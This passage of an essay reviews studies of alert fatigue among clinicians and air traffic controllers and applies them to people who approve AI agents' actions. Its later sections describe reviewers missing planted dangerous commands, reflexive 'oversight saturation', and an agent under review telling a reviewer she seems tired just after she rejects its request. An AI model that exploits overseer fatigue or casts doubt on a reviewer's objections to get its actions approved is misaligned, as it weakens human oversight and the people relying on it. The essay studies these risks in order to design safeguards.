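Doctors' and nurses' responses to hospital software warnings are good evidence about the effects of repetition and relevance, because a clinician can receive thousands of warnings a year and the software records each response. They reveal little about how people take remarks on their own feelings, since most of the warnings concern a prescription or a patient. Clinicians dismiss most of the warnings, often for good reasons.

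### How an alert reaches a clinician

Software generates drug alerts by comparing a doctor's order with the patient's record, including other drugs and allergies. The doctor can accept the alert, for instance by changing the order, or override it and go ahead. Reminders about recommended care, such as a flu vaccine, usually appear when the doctor opens the patient's record.

A clinician can override an alert and still act on it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a reminder about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared (60%), but the most common reason they chose was that they would measure the blood pressure again. Others planned to review the chart or talk to the patient. Some may have clicked the first plausible reason, but many were probably acting on the alert in their own way.

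Override rates are even higher for drug interaction alerts. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) combined the results of earlier studies and estimated a rate of about 80%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reported a rate of 90% across 16 studies.

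### Justified and harmful overrides

An override rate is almost useless as a measure of safety unless someone checks which overrides were mistakes. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3% to over 90%. Most researchers don't report this share. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three covered whether overrides were appropriate and only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue.

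*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at the 62 primary care providers with the highest override rates in practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Even in this group, reviewers judged most overrides appropriate (68% of 496). The rest put patients at risk of sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and other harm.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reports 16.5 harmful drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, about six times the rate for appropriate ones (2.7 per 100). Most inappropriate overrides still led to no recorded harm. A doctor who wrongly dismisses an alert will therefore usually see nothing bad happen, which makes it easy to dismiss the next one.

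Many overrides are also deliberate. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors had to contact a pharmacist for a password, which changed daily, before overriding an alert. They still overrode 65% of alerts. Inattention can't explain those decisions, because the doctors had just discussed the danger with a pharmacist.

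### Overload or desensitisation?

Researchers have proposed two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians receive more alerts than they have the time or attention to sort through. The other is desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. Hospitals should remove useless alerts if the problem is overload, and retire old alerts or change how they look if it is desensitisation.

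*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations with the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts. About a quarter of her reminders were repeats of ones she had already seen for the same patient that year.

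Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. The likelihood of acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder, so if a clinician with three reminders per visit accepted 20% of them, one with four would be expected to accept 14%, and one with five about 10%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats, for example 18% instead of 20%.

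Clinicians who saw more patients over the year were no less likely to accept alerts. Ancker and colleagues conclude that overload comes from complex work and uninformative alerts, not from the amount of work. But an annual count of patients doesn't measure how rushed a clinician was at a given moment, and the researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit the overload explanation well. They may have done so because their patients took more drugs and had different needs.

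Overriding reminders may also lead to more repeats, because a reminder about an overdue test is likely to return if nobody orders the test. The study compared clinicians without changing what any of them saw, so it can't separate this effect from the effect of repeats on overrides.

Clinicians' responses to repeated reminders suggest that they often stuck to an earlier decision. They overrode 88% of later appearances when they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. A doctor who had a good reason not to order a test in January may well have the same reason in March.

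To test desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked six new reminders to see whether acceptance peaked early and then declined. Only a flu vaccine reminder for older patients showed that pattern, and its decline probably reflected patients who had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders are a small sample, and these clinicians were already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may never have given a new one their full attention. A study that the paper cites does point to desensitisation, with the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial falling from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

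In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) found that past exposure to alerts strongly affected how physicians responded. They used records of 55,649 visits to 418 physicians to study an alert that appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression. The alert did not interrupt the physicians' work, and they could respond by, for example, recording a diagnosis or noting that treatment had begun.

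| Alerts of any kind the doctor had seen in the past 90 days (drug alerts excluded) | Estimated response to the depression alert |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39.3% |
| 125–333 | 42.0% |
| 334–720 | 31.5% |
| More than 720 | 19.8% |

Other alerts in the same visit made less difference. Doctors responded to an estimated 35% of depression alerts that appeared alone and 30% of those that appeared with three or more others. In June 2019 the average number of competing alerts doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 per visit, but doctors' responses declined gradually over the following months. If overload in the moment were the cause, responses should have dropped suddenly, so the slow decline suggests that doctors were learning to pay less attention.

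These findings conflict less than they appear to. Ancker and colleagues looked at whether clinicians tired of one particular reminder, while Murad and colleagues measured how all recent alerts affected the response to one. Clinicians can ignore a useful alert because of the useless ones around it. If the same is true of machines that comment on feelings, a person could ignore a well-timed remark about stress because their watch has already buzzed forty times that day about steps, messages and the weather.

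### Crying wolf

In the "cry wolf" effect, people respond less to alarms after many have proved false. On one account, people match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and the rest used an all-or-nothing strategy.

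Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms produces more mistakes than necessary when true and false alarms look the same. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time, but someone who responds to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If 25% are true, ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time and matching is again right 62.5%.

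That calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If ignoring a true alarm does harm *M* and responding to a false one costs *F*, a person should respond whenever the share of true alarms is above

*F* / (*F* + *M*)

When a missed alarm is 19 times as bad as a needless response, responding is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 20 is true. Clinicians seem to reason in roughly this way. One clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said, "For things that are more serious, having false positives is tolerable."

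People's responses also depend on whether they can check an alarm. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students do arithmetic in a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system flagged faulty containers. The students could not inspect the containers. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. Those who expected mostly false alarms had good reason to ignore them, because doing so left more time for the arithmetic.

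In the next experiment, 80 other students could inspect a container, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, the students inspected most of the containers instead of ignoring the alarm. Inspecting took time from their other work, and students in the groups whose alarms were true half the time or less completed about 61 arithmetic tasks on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Lengthening the inspection to 14 seconds changed little.

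*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) found no cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers, possibly because they could check whether an alert was true. The study examined 497 warnings that two aircraft were getting too close, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared, so they were evidently watching the aircraft themselves.

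Experiments with drivers have given mixed results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning sounds whether the system was fairly reliable or not. The paper cites some simulator studies in which false alarms reduced compliance and others in which compliance hardly changed.

People also have to discover that an alarm was false before they can learn from it to ignore the next one. A doctor can see from the chart that an alert was pointless, but someone whose watch labels her stressed has no such record to check. Like the people who trusted the random E-meter, she may keep believing a detector that is usually wrong. She may still tire of it if its remarks never lead to anything useful.

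### What has restored attention

The simplest remedy is to send fewer alerts. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports that 81% of physicians felt overwhelmed by alerts and 55% dismissed them unread. The hospital removed about 13,000 alerts a month with no apparent change in prescribing. This suggests the removed alerts had little effect on prescribing, though it doesn't show that doctors paid more attention to the rest.

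A falling override rate doesn't show that clinicians are paying more attention to alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose pharmacists had been overriding 930 of every 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode. They would then override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, without treating any alert differently. A better test is whether clinicians respond more often than before to the alerts that remain.

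Many hospitals also sort alerts by severity. The hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* used three levels:

| Level of alert | Alerts | Share that stopped the prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

These huge differences don't show that labels restore attention, because the levels covered different kinds of error and a doctor may have had little choice about a mandatory alert. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a Belgian hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts, even though the hospital reserved alerts for interactions it classed as "very severe". Calling an alert severe evidently has little effect if doctors disagree with the rating.

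Better targeting looks more promising. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes alerts about common painkillers that appeared only for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%, far above the usual rate for drug interaction alerts. They accepted 96% of alerts for patients with no record of taking such a drug, but only 40% for patients who had taken one before. A clinician may know that a patient has already taken the drug safely, which the genetic rule doesn't take into account.

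*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) uses software to find allergy warnings that are probably wrong because the patient has since tolerated the drug. This seems safer than training a filter only on which alerts doctors override, because that filter would also hide alerts that doctors were wrong to override.

*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that MedAware, a machine-learning system used at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, gave close to 100 times fewer alerts than the older software. Its alerts were five times as clinically relevant and caused more than eight times as many prescribing changes. That last figure probably compares the share of alerts that led to a change. If it compared total changes, each MedAware alert would have been about 800 times as likely to change a prescription, which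 is possible only if fewer than one in 800 of the old alerts had done so.

In a study at two medical centres in Boston, MedAware generated 10,668 alerts, 68% of which the existing system would not have produced. Reviewers judged about 80% of a sample clinically valid. That is much better than most alert systems, but a valid alert doesn't necessarily change what a clinician does. The evidence for severity levels, required justifications and machine-learning filters comes from single-site studies, according to the 2026 review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*.

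### Telling clinicians about their own stress

Very little research has tested what happens when software tells clinicians that they themselves are stressed, tired or burning out. Most related studies have examined whether clinicians will wear a sensor and whether its readings are meaningful.

*Objective Biobehavioral Measures Reflect Burnout States and Temporal Changes* (2026) found that nurses were willing to wear a device and that measures based on heart rate were associated with changes in emotional exhaustion, a central part of burnout. The researchers suggested that real-time feedback could help nurses look after themselves better, but they didn't test this. In *Investigating the Feasibility of Using a Wearable Device*, emergency nurses and trainee doctors wore wristbands for six weeks and could look up their own data on a website. The study measured whether they used and accepted the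 device. Looking up a reading is also quite different from receiving an unprompted comment during a shift.

A closer case is *Feasibility and Acceptability of a Mindfulness App Intervention for Healthcare Worker Families* (2026), which gave participants a smartwatch and an app with brief prompts and audio exercises. In written or spoken feedback, 20.6% described the brief prompts as effective for managing stress, 5.9% said wearing the watch made them anxious, and 4.9% said they couldn't wear it at work. These percentages count only people who raised each point, so they don't show how many would have agreed if asked. The participants also included healthcare workers' family members, not just the workers.

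Some devices are unsuitable for clinical work whatever people think of their readings. *Advancing Rural Health Through Nursing Education, Community Partnerships, Research, and Workforce Development* (2026) describes a trial in which nursing students wore stress sensors during a simulation. The researchers concluded that staff could not use the sensors in practice because they got in the way of certain procedures and could interfere with hygiene.

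Hospitals could also try to infer exhaustion from activity in the records system, such as a doctor finishing her notes at midnight. None of these studies tested how clinicians would react to that.

Burnout is at least a common problem. *Wearable Technologies for Detecting Burnout and Well-Being in Health Care Professionals* cites estimates that 35% to 54% of US nurses and physicians have it, so a decent detector's alerts would be right much more often than alerts for a rare condition. But a burnt-out nurse may already know it, just as many drowsy drivers knew they were tired. Only her managers can shorten her shifts, and sending them the reading would raise the same fears that office workers and truckers had about their employers.

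### Where the comparison breaks down

Ignoring an irrelevant alert is rational and need not involve resentment. A doctor who dismisses her fifth reminder about a vaccine the patient has refused isn't showing reactance, because nobody has threatened her freedom. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns against equating overrides with fatigue, inattention or unsafe care. By the same logic, a high dismissal rate for stress prompts wouldn't show that workers felt insulted.

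Timing can also make a relevant alert useless. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), a clinician described opening a chart "with a very specific goal" and getting an alert about something else. Someone concentrating on a spreadsheet might dismiss an AI's prompt about stress for the same reason, even if she agreed with it.

Clinicians sometimes go beyond filtering alerts to something more like resistance. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from devices worn by patients. The effects on staff were mainly negative in 30 of them, and nurses sometimes deliberately disabled or avoided the alarms. They did this to get their work done, so disabling an alarm is weak evidence that someone dislikes being monitored.

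People may also tire of remarks about their feelings more slowly than clinicians tire of alerts. A drug alert often repeats a fact the doctor has already considered, whereas two remarks about stress from a watch on the same day can refer to separate events. But if the watch recommends the same breathing exercise both times, its wearer may well treat the second remark as a repeat.

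## What follows for people who oversee AI, or are supervised by it?

People who approve an AI's actions seem to miss more of the dangerous ones as a session goes on, so a system that detected their tiredness and pointed it out could in principle help. We found no studies that tested this. The idea also has a serious flaw if the comment comes from the AI under review, because that AI's task goes ahead if the reviewer gives in.

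Much of this work now involves AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files or running commands on a company's servers. An overseer checks what the agent does and can stop it. If the overseer stops reading the agent's requests, there may be no other safeguard, whereas a doctor who stops reading drug alerts still has her own judgement about the prescription.

### How well do people review an AI's actions?

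Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to the requests. Users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are probably harmless.

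Anthropic also ran a more direct test, in which it paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, an automatic check that replaces most requests, blocked 89% of the same commands.

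Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. The drop from 17% to 5% may also overstate the effect of fatigue. Testers who click quickly get through more requests, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

I think the initial 17% catch rate matters more than the drop. Even if a perfectly timed remark made all reviewers as alert as they were in their first few minutes, they would still approve about five in six dangerous commands.

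Reviewers also change over months in ways that a night's sleep won't reverse. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months, and the table compares the first and last tenths of people's reviews.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
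| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the period, so reviewers may simply have found less to criticise. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, which counts against reviewers becoming more lenient in general, but this could also happen if the agents had improved and the human programmers had not. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. This is some evidence for habit, although experience and date are hard to separate because everyone gains experience over time.

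Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study, checked the AI's work less when the stakes were low or they trusted the AI, which is often sensible. But some accounts suggested that people could start checking less without noticing until something visibly failed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects. They had run general-purpose checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault. A fatigue monitor would not have helped an alert person who was making that mistake. It might have made things worse if she took the lack of a warning as a sign that her checking was good enough.

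The volume of work adds to the problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for cases where agents act faster than people can review them and reviewers approve actions by reflex. It warns that this can go unnoticed for a long time before anything goes wrong.

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is when she has to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same is happening with AI agents. Claude Code's auto mode could have this effect. If it blocks three of Claude's actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and by then she may not have looked at the task for hours.

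### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies that provide high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine. The article does not mention fatigue or stress, although an overseer who knows about automation bias can still be too tired to check the system's output.

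The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". A regulator could reasonably take "support" to include breaks and manageable shifts, but the article doesn't define the word.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 14 may never protect the person who approves its commands. But the high-risk rules would generally cover software that evaluates her work.

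### What happened when software monitored air traffic controllers

The nearest direct evidence comes from air traffic control, where automation may leave controllers mostly watching. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, asked 14 professional Italian controllers to supervise simulated traffic at Munich airport. Software handled almost everything, and the controllers had to step in only if aircraft came dangerously close to each other. Scalp electrodes recorded the controllers' brain activity, which a program converted into a vigilance score.

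Each controller completed two 45-minute sessions. In one, the level of automation stayed fixed. In the other, the program checked the vigilance score every five minutes and handed back some of the work if the score had mostly been low. The controller then had to resolve potential conflicts herself, and the display highlighted aircraft she had not looked at for a while.

Controllers' vigilance fell by 21.4% over the adaptive session, compared with 49.9% over the fixed one. In the adaptive session, they also spent less of their time in a low-vigilance state (39%, compared with 60%) and looked at new aircraft sooner.

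When the controllers' attention slipped, the program gave them more to do but never told them about the lapse. They did not learn the purpose of the study until afterwards. On average, they rated the adaptive session as more demanding but less frustrating, although neither difference was statistically significant.

The result is promising but hard to interpret. The program had learned to recognise low vigilance from the end of a dull 15-minute task, so a low score may partly mean that the controller had nothing to do. Giving her work would then raise the score even if she was no better at spotting danger. Di Flumeri and colleagues could not measure the controllers' performance because the highly automated system required almost no action from them. They also did not test whether handing back work at random times would work just as well. Four of the researchers worked for BrainSigns, a company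 in this field, and had a patent on the method behind the score.

Some of the same researchers had earlier studied overload. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (2016), Aricò, Borghini and colleagues had 12 student controllers in Toulouse manage simulated air traffic. When the students' brain activity suggested a high workload, the display hid non-critical alarms and aircraft that would not enter their area. The students responded faster with this help but did not report a significantly lower workload. The simpler display might have been just as useful if left on throughout, but the experiment did not test this.

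Quietly changing an overseer's work therefore has some experimental support. Neither experiment tested telling her about her state, so they don't support doing that. Nor did either test whether controllers would accept brain monitoring in their real jobs. An overseer, like a driver whose car silently adapts to her mood, also can't correct a reading she never sees.

No comparable trial turned up for control-room operators, security analysts, content moderators, people who oversee AI agents, or data labellers, whose judgements help train AI. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and "guardian agents" that would alert users when their oversight slips, but they do not test these ideas. Results from controllers may not apply to these other jobs. For example, a content moderator may lose concentration because the material is upsetting, and giving her more of it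 would be unlikely to help.

A company that already uses AI agents could run the missing experiment. It could plant harmless test commands that reviewers should reject, as Anthropic did, and wait for each reviewer's fatigue reading to cross a threshold. It would then randomly assign her a remark about her fatigue, a change of task, a break or nothing, and compare how many planted commands each group caught. It would also need to count how many safe commands each group rejected, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted one.

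### A rejection late in a shift

Suppose a reviewer is in the eighth hour of her shift when an AI agent asks permission to delete an old customer database. She rejects the request because she can't find a backup. A message then appears on her screen: "You seem tired."

The message is irrelevant to whether a backup exists. It may be true, and she may welcome it. But because it comes straight after her rejection, it implies that the rejection was a mistake. She may doubt a sound decision, since people sometimes defer to a machine even about their own feelings. Or she may resent the message and defend a bad decision more stubbornly.

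Whether a reviewer's tiredness should count against her rejection of a request depends on which mistakes tired reviewers make. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests are dangerous. A fresh reviewer rejects 17 of the dangerous requests, in line with the early rate in Anthropic's test, and 3% of the safe ones, or 297. Only about 5% of her rejections are correct, because dangerous requests are rare. A tired reviewer rejects only five dangerous requests. If she also rejects fewer safe ones, say 1% (99), about 5% of her rejections are still correct. If she still rejects 3% of the safe ones, less than 2% of her rejections are correct.

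Anthropic does not report how many safe commands its testers refused, so we can't tell which case is closer to reality. But its results suggest that people approve too much late in a session, which is a reason to recheck the reviewer's approvals before her rejections. A wrong approval could also do more harm, since it could destroy the only copy of the data, while a wrong rejection delays the deletion until morning.

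### When a separate monitor makes the remark

A separate monitor has no task to finish, and its designers can make its comments independent of whether the reviewer approves or rejects a request. Anyone with the records could check this. If the reviewer approves 97% of requests, like the average Claude Code user, such a monitor would usually comment after an approval. A monitor that commented mostly after rejections would be biased, even if every remark were true.

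The monitor would probably be right more often at the end of a long shift than in the morning, because tiredness is more common then. Inferring poor oversight from her behaviour would be harder, because *Looks Fine to Me* found that no single behaviour consistently indicated good or bad oversight. A two-second approval may mean she is careless, or she may have seen the same harmless command a hundred times.

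A separate monitor is also only as neutral as the organisation that runs it. An employer who wants more tasks finished might be happy for reviewers to see their own objections as symptoms of fatigue.

### When the agent under review makes the remark

The same message is harder to trust when it comes from the agent whose request the reviewer has just rejected. This is a conflict of interest even if the agent has no feelings or plan. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. If the reviewer drops her objection, the agent scores better on both.

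Training could make the conflict worse. A tired overseer may approve a request because the explanation reads smoothly. If the developer counts her approval as a success, training may reinforce whatever tends to win approval from tired people, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. In principle, it could also reinforce sympathetic remarks about tiredness, without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues describe the general problem as a risk, but their paper has no evidence that it has happened with such remarks.

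The agent might still be right. It has exchanged messages with her all evening and may have noticed that her replies have become shorter and less consistent. People ordinarily deal with this by separating the observation from the conclusion. When a car salesman tells a customer that she looks tired, she can agree with him and still refuse to sign the contract.

Designers could keep the useful part of the remark by removing what the agent gains from it. For example, whenever the agent suggests a break, the system could block the rejected request until a rested person has examined it. The agent could also talk about the work instead of the reviewer, saying that the deletion can wait until morning. This would give her a reason to stop without casting doubt on her decision.

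Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an overseer should not benefit when the AI's output wins approval. By the same reasoning, an agent that benefits from approval shouldn't assess its overseer. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. A company could check remarks about the user's state in the same way.

### What the label does to her credibility

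The remark may affect how others see the reviewer, as well as how she sees herself. If "Rejected. Reviewer fatigued" appears in the log, a manager who wants the database deleted can use it as an excuse to overrule her.

Frasca and colleagues (2022) studied a related effect between people. In one experiment, 86 participants read about a disagreement in which someone told either a woman or a man to "calm down". The participants judged the woman's argument less legitimate, and the results suggest this was because they saw her as more emotional. A second experiment, with 126 participants and different stories, found the same effect when the story explicitly labelled the character "emotional".

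These results apply only partly to the reviewer. The samples were small, the participants were onlookers reading short stories, and the remark came from a person. The main comparison was between a woman and a man who received the same remark, so it gives stronger evidence that the label harms women more than men, and weaker evidence that it harms everyone. "Tired" also doesn't carry the same stereotype as "emotional", and tiredness can impair judgement.

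The findings are more relevant if the software writes "you seem frustrated" where other people can read it. Even if it made this remark equally often to men and women, it could damage the women's credibility more. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work would not cover the remark if the software relied only on what the person typed.

### When an AI manager makes the remark

Now suppose the message comes from an AI that assigns the reviewer's work, sets her shifts and scores her performance. Like the dispatchers at the Australian freight company, it can act on her tiredness, for example by sending the next request to a colleague. But it also has power over her, so she may take the message as the start of a bad appraisal.

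Research on performance feedback gives some idea of how she might respond. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) analysed an experiment in which a large financial services company randomly assigned 265 employees to receive feedback from an AI or a human manager. The company also randomly varied which source it told employees the feedback came from, so some were told that AI feedback came from a manager, and others that a manager's feedback came from an AI.

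Employees who received the AI's feedback performed 12.9% better than those who received a manager's, probably because the AI identified more mistakes and suggested more corrections. But employees who believed the feedback came from an AI performed 5.4% worse than those who believed it came from a manager. They trusted its quality less and worried more about losing their jobs. If the two effects simply combine, employees who are told the true source of their feedback would still perform about 7% better with the AI's than with a manager's.

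The AI label did less harm among longer-serving employees. Tong and colleagues therefore suggest that experienced staff get feedback from AI and newcomers get it from human managers. A new reviewer might likewise take "you seem tired" better from a person, though the experiment did not test remarks about how someone seemed to feel.

The feedback was on well-defined tasks, so employees could presumably try a suggestion and see whether it helped. A comment like "You seem tired" is harder to check, and the reviewer learns nothing about her job from it. An AI that is good at finding errors in someone's work may still be bad at recognising fatigue.

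People respond less favorably when they are told that a comment came from AI, which gives companies a reason to hide the AI's role. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will limit this, because employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI on them.

An AI manager also both gives feedback and evaluates, two roles that workers prefer to keep apart. In the surveillance experiments described earlier, people felt more autonomy when an algorithm gave them feedback than when it evaluated them. A reviewer can't be sure that a remark is only feedback if the same system scores her work. And if the company judges the AI manager by how many tasks its agents finish, the manager has the same conflict of interest as the agent she is reviewing, and it also controls her shifts.

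### Who should receive the reading, and what may it affect?

The reviewer should be the first to receive the AI's reading of her emotional state, and her manager should normally see only figures for a whole team. Researchers have tested part of this rule in several studies, where workers were more willing to accept monitoring when the results stayed with them. The claim that the rule would also make them better reviewers is an inference. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a company could reuse data about the quality of someone's oversight to evaluate that person's performance.

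The freight company's results support an exception for dangerous work, because fatigue events fell most once dispatchers received reports. When a mistake could kill someone, it is reasonable to notify a person who can arrange relief, provided the report cannot affect pay or discipline. Applying this to people who oversee AI is also an inference, as is the rule that the agent under review should never receive the reading. The agent doesn't need the reading to do its task, and a separate monitor can suggest a break.

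An AI's reading of a reviewer's emotional state should not weaken her rejection of an agent's request. The request should stay blocked until someone has examined her reason for rejecting it, which in the example means checking for a backup. But the reading could reasonably prompt a second look at her recent approvals. Anthropic's test supports the idea that reviewers approve too much late in a session, but both rules are inferences. An exhausted reviewer could hold up good work under these rules, but a colleague could clear the request in a few minutes.

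Offering reviewers rest should provoke less reactance than imposing it, because they can refuse, but most of the drowsy drivers in the simulator studies kept driving. Imposing rest on the basis of a reading penalizes reviewers who don't need it whenever the reading is wrong. A sensible compromise is to schedule breaks and rotation for everyone who reviews high-stakes actions, and to use readings only to offer extra rest. A scheduled break doesn't imply anything about how a particular person is coping. This compromise is also an inference, since no trial of it was found among people who oversee AI.

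If the company makes the reviewer rest right after she rejects a request, a colleague may take it over and approve it without seeing her reason. The company would then have in effect overruled her, so it should pass her reason on with the request.

Companies could also measure the quality of reviews instead of guessing how reviewers feel. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit proposals, checking a sample of reviews, and planting faulty proposals that the system blocks before they can do harm. If reviewers approve everything as a formality, the paper argues, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states.

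A reviewer can check a remark like "You missed one of the last three test commands" without having to accept a machine's account of how she feels. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted commands can reveal lapses. None of these sources tests whether telling people about their misses makes them more careful, or Mitchell and colleagues' suggestion that a missed test could trigger a break. If the results affected pay, reviewers might concentrate on spotting the tests instead of real dangers.

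There is better evidence for reducing the number of requests than for any remark about tiredness. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that people approved, while people blocked six that it allowed. The choice of agent can also affect the workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems with almost the same accuracy. To reach the same level of reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

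People may also pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. This is only weak evidence of better oversight, because they may reject many plans when they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so some of them will make those decisions at the end of a long shift.
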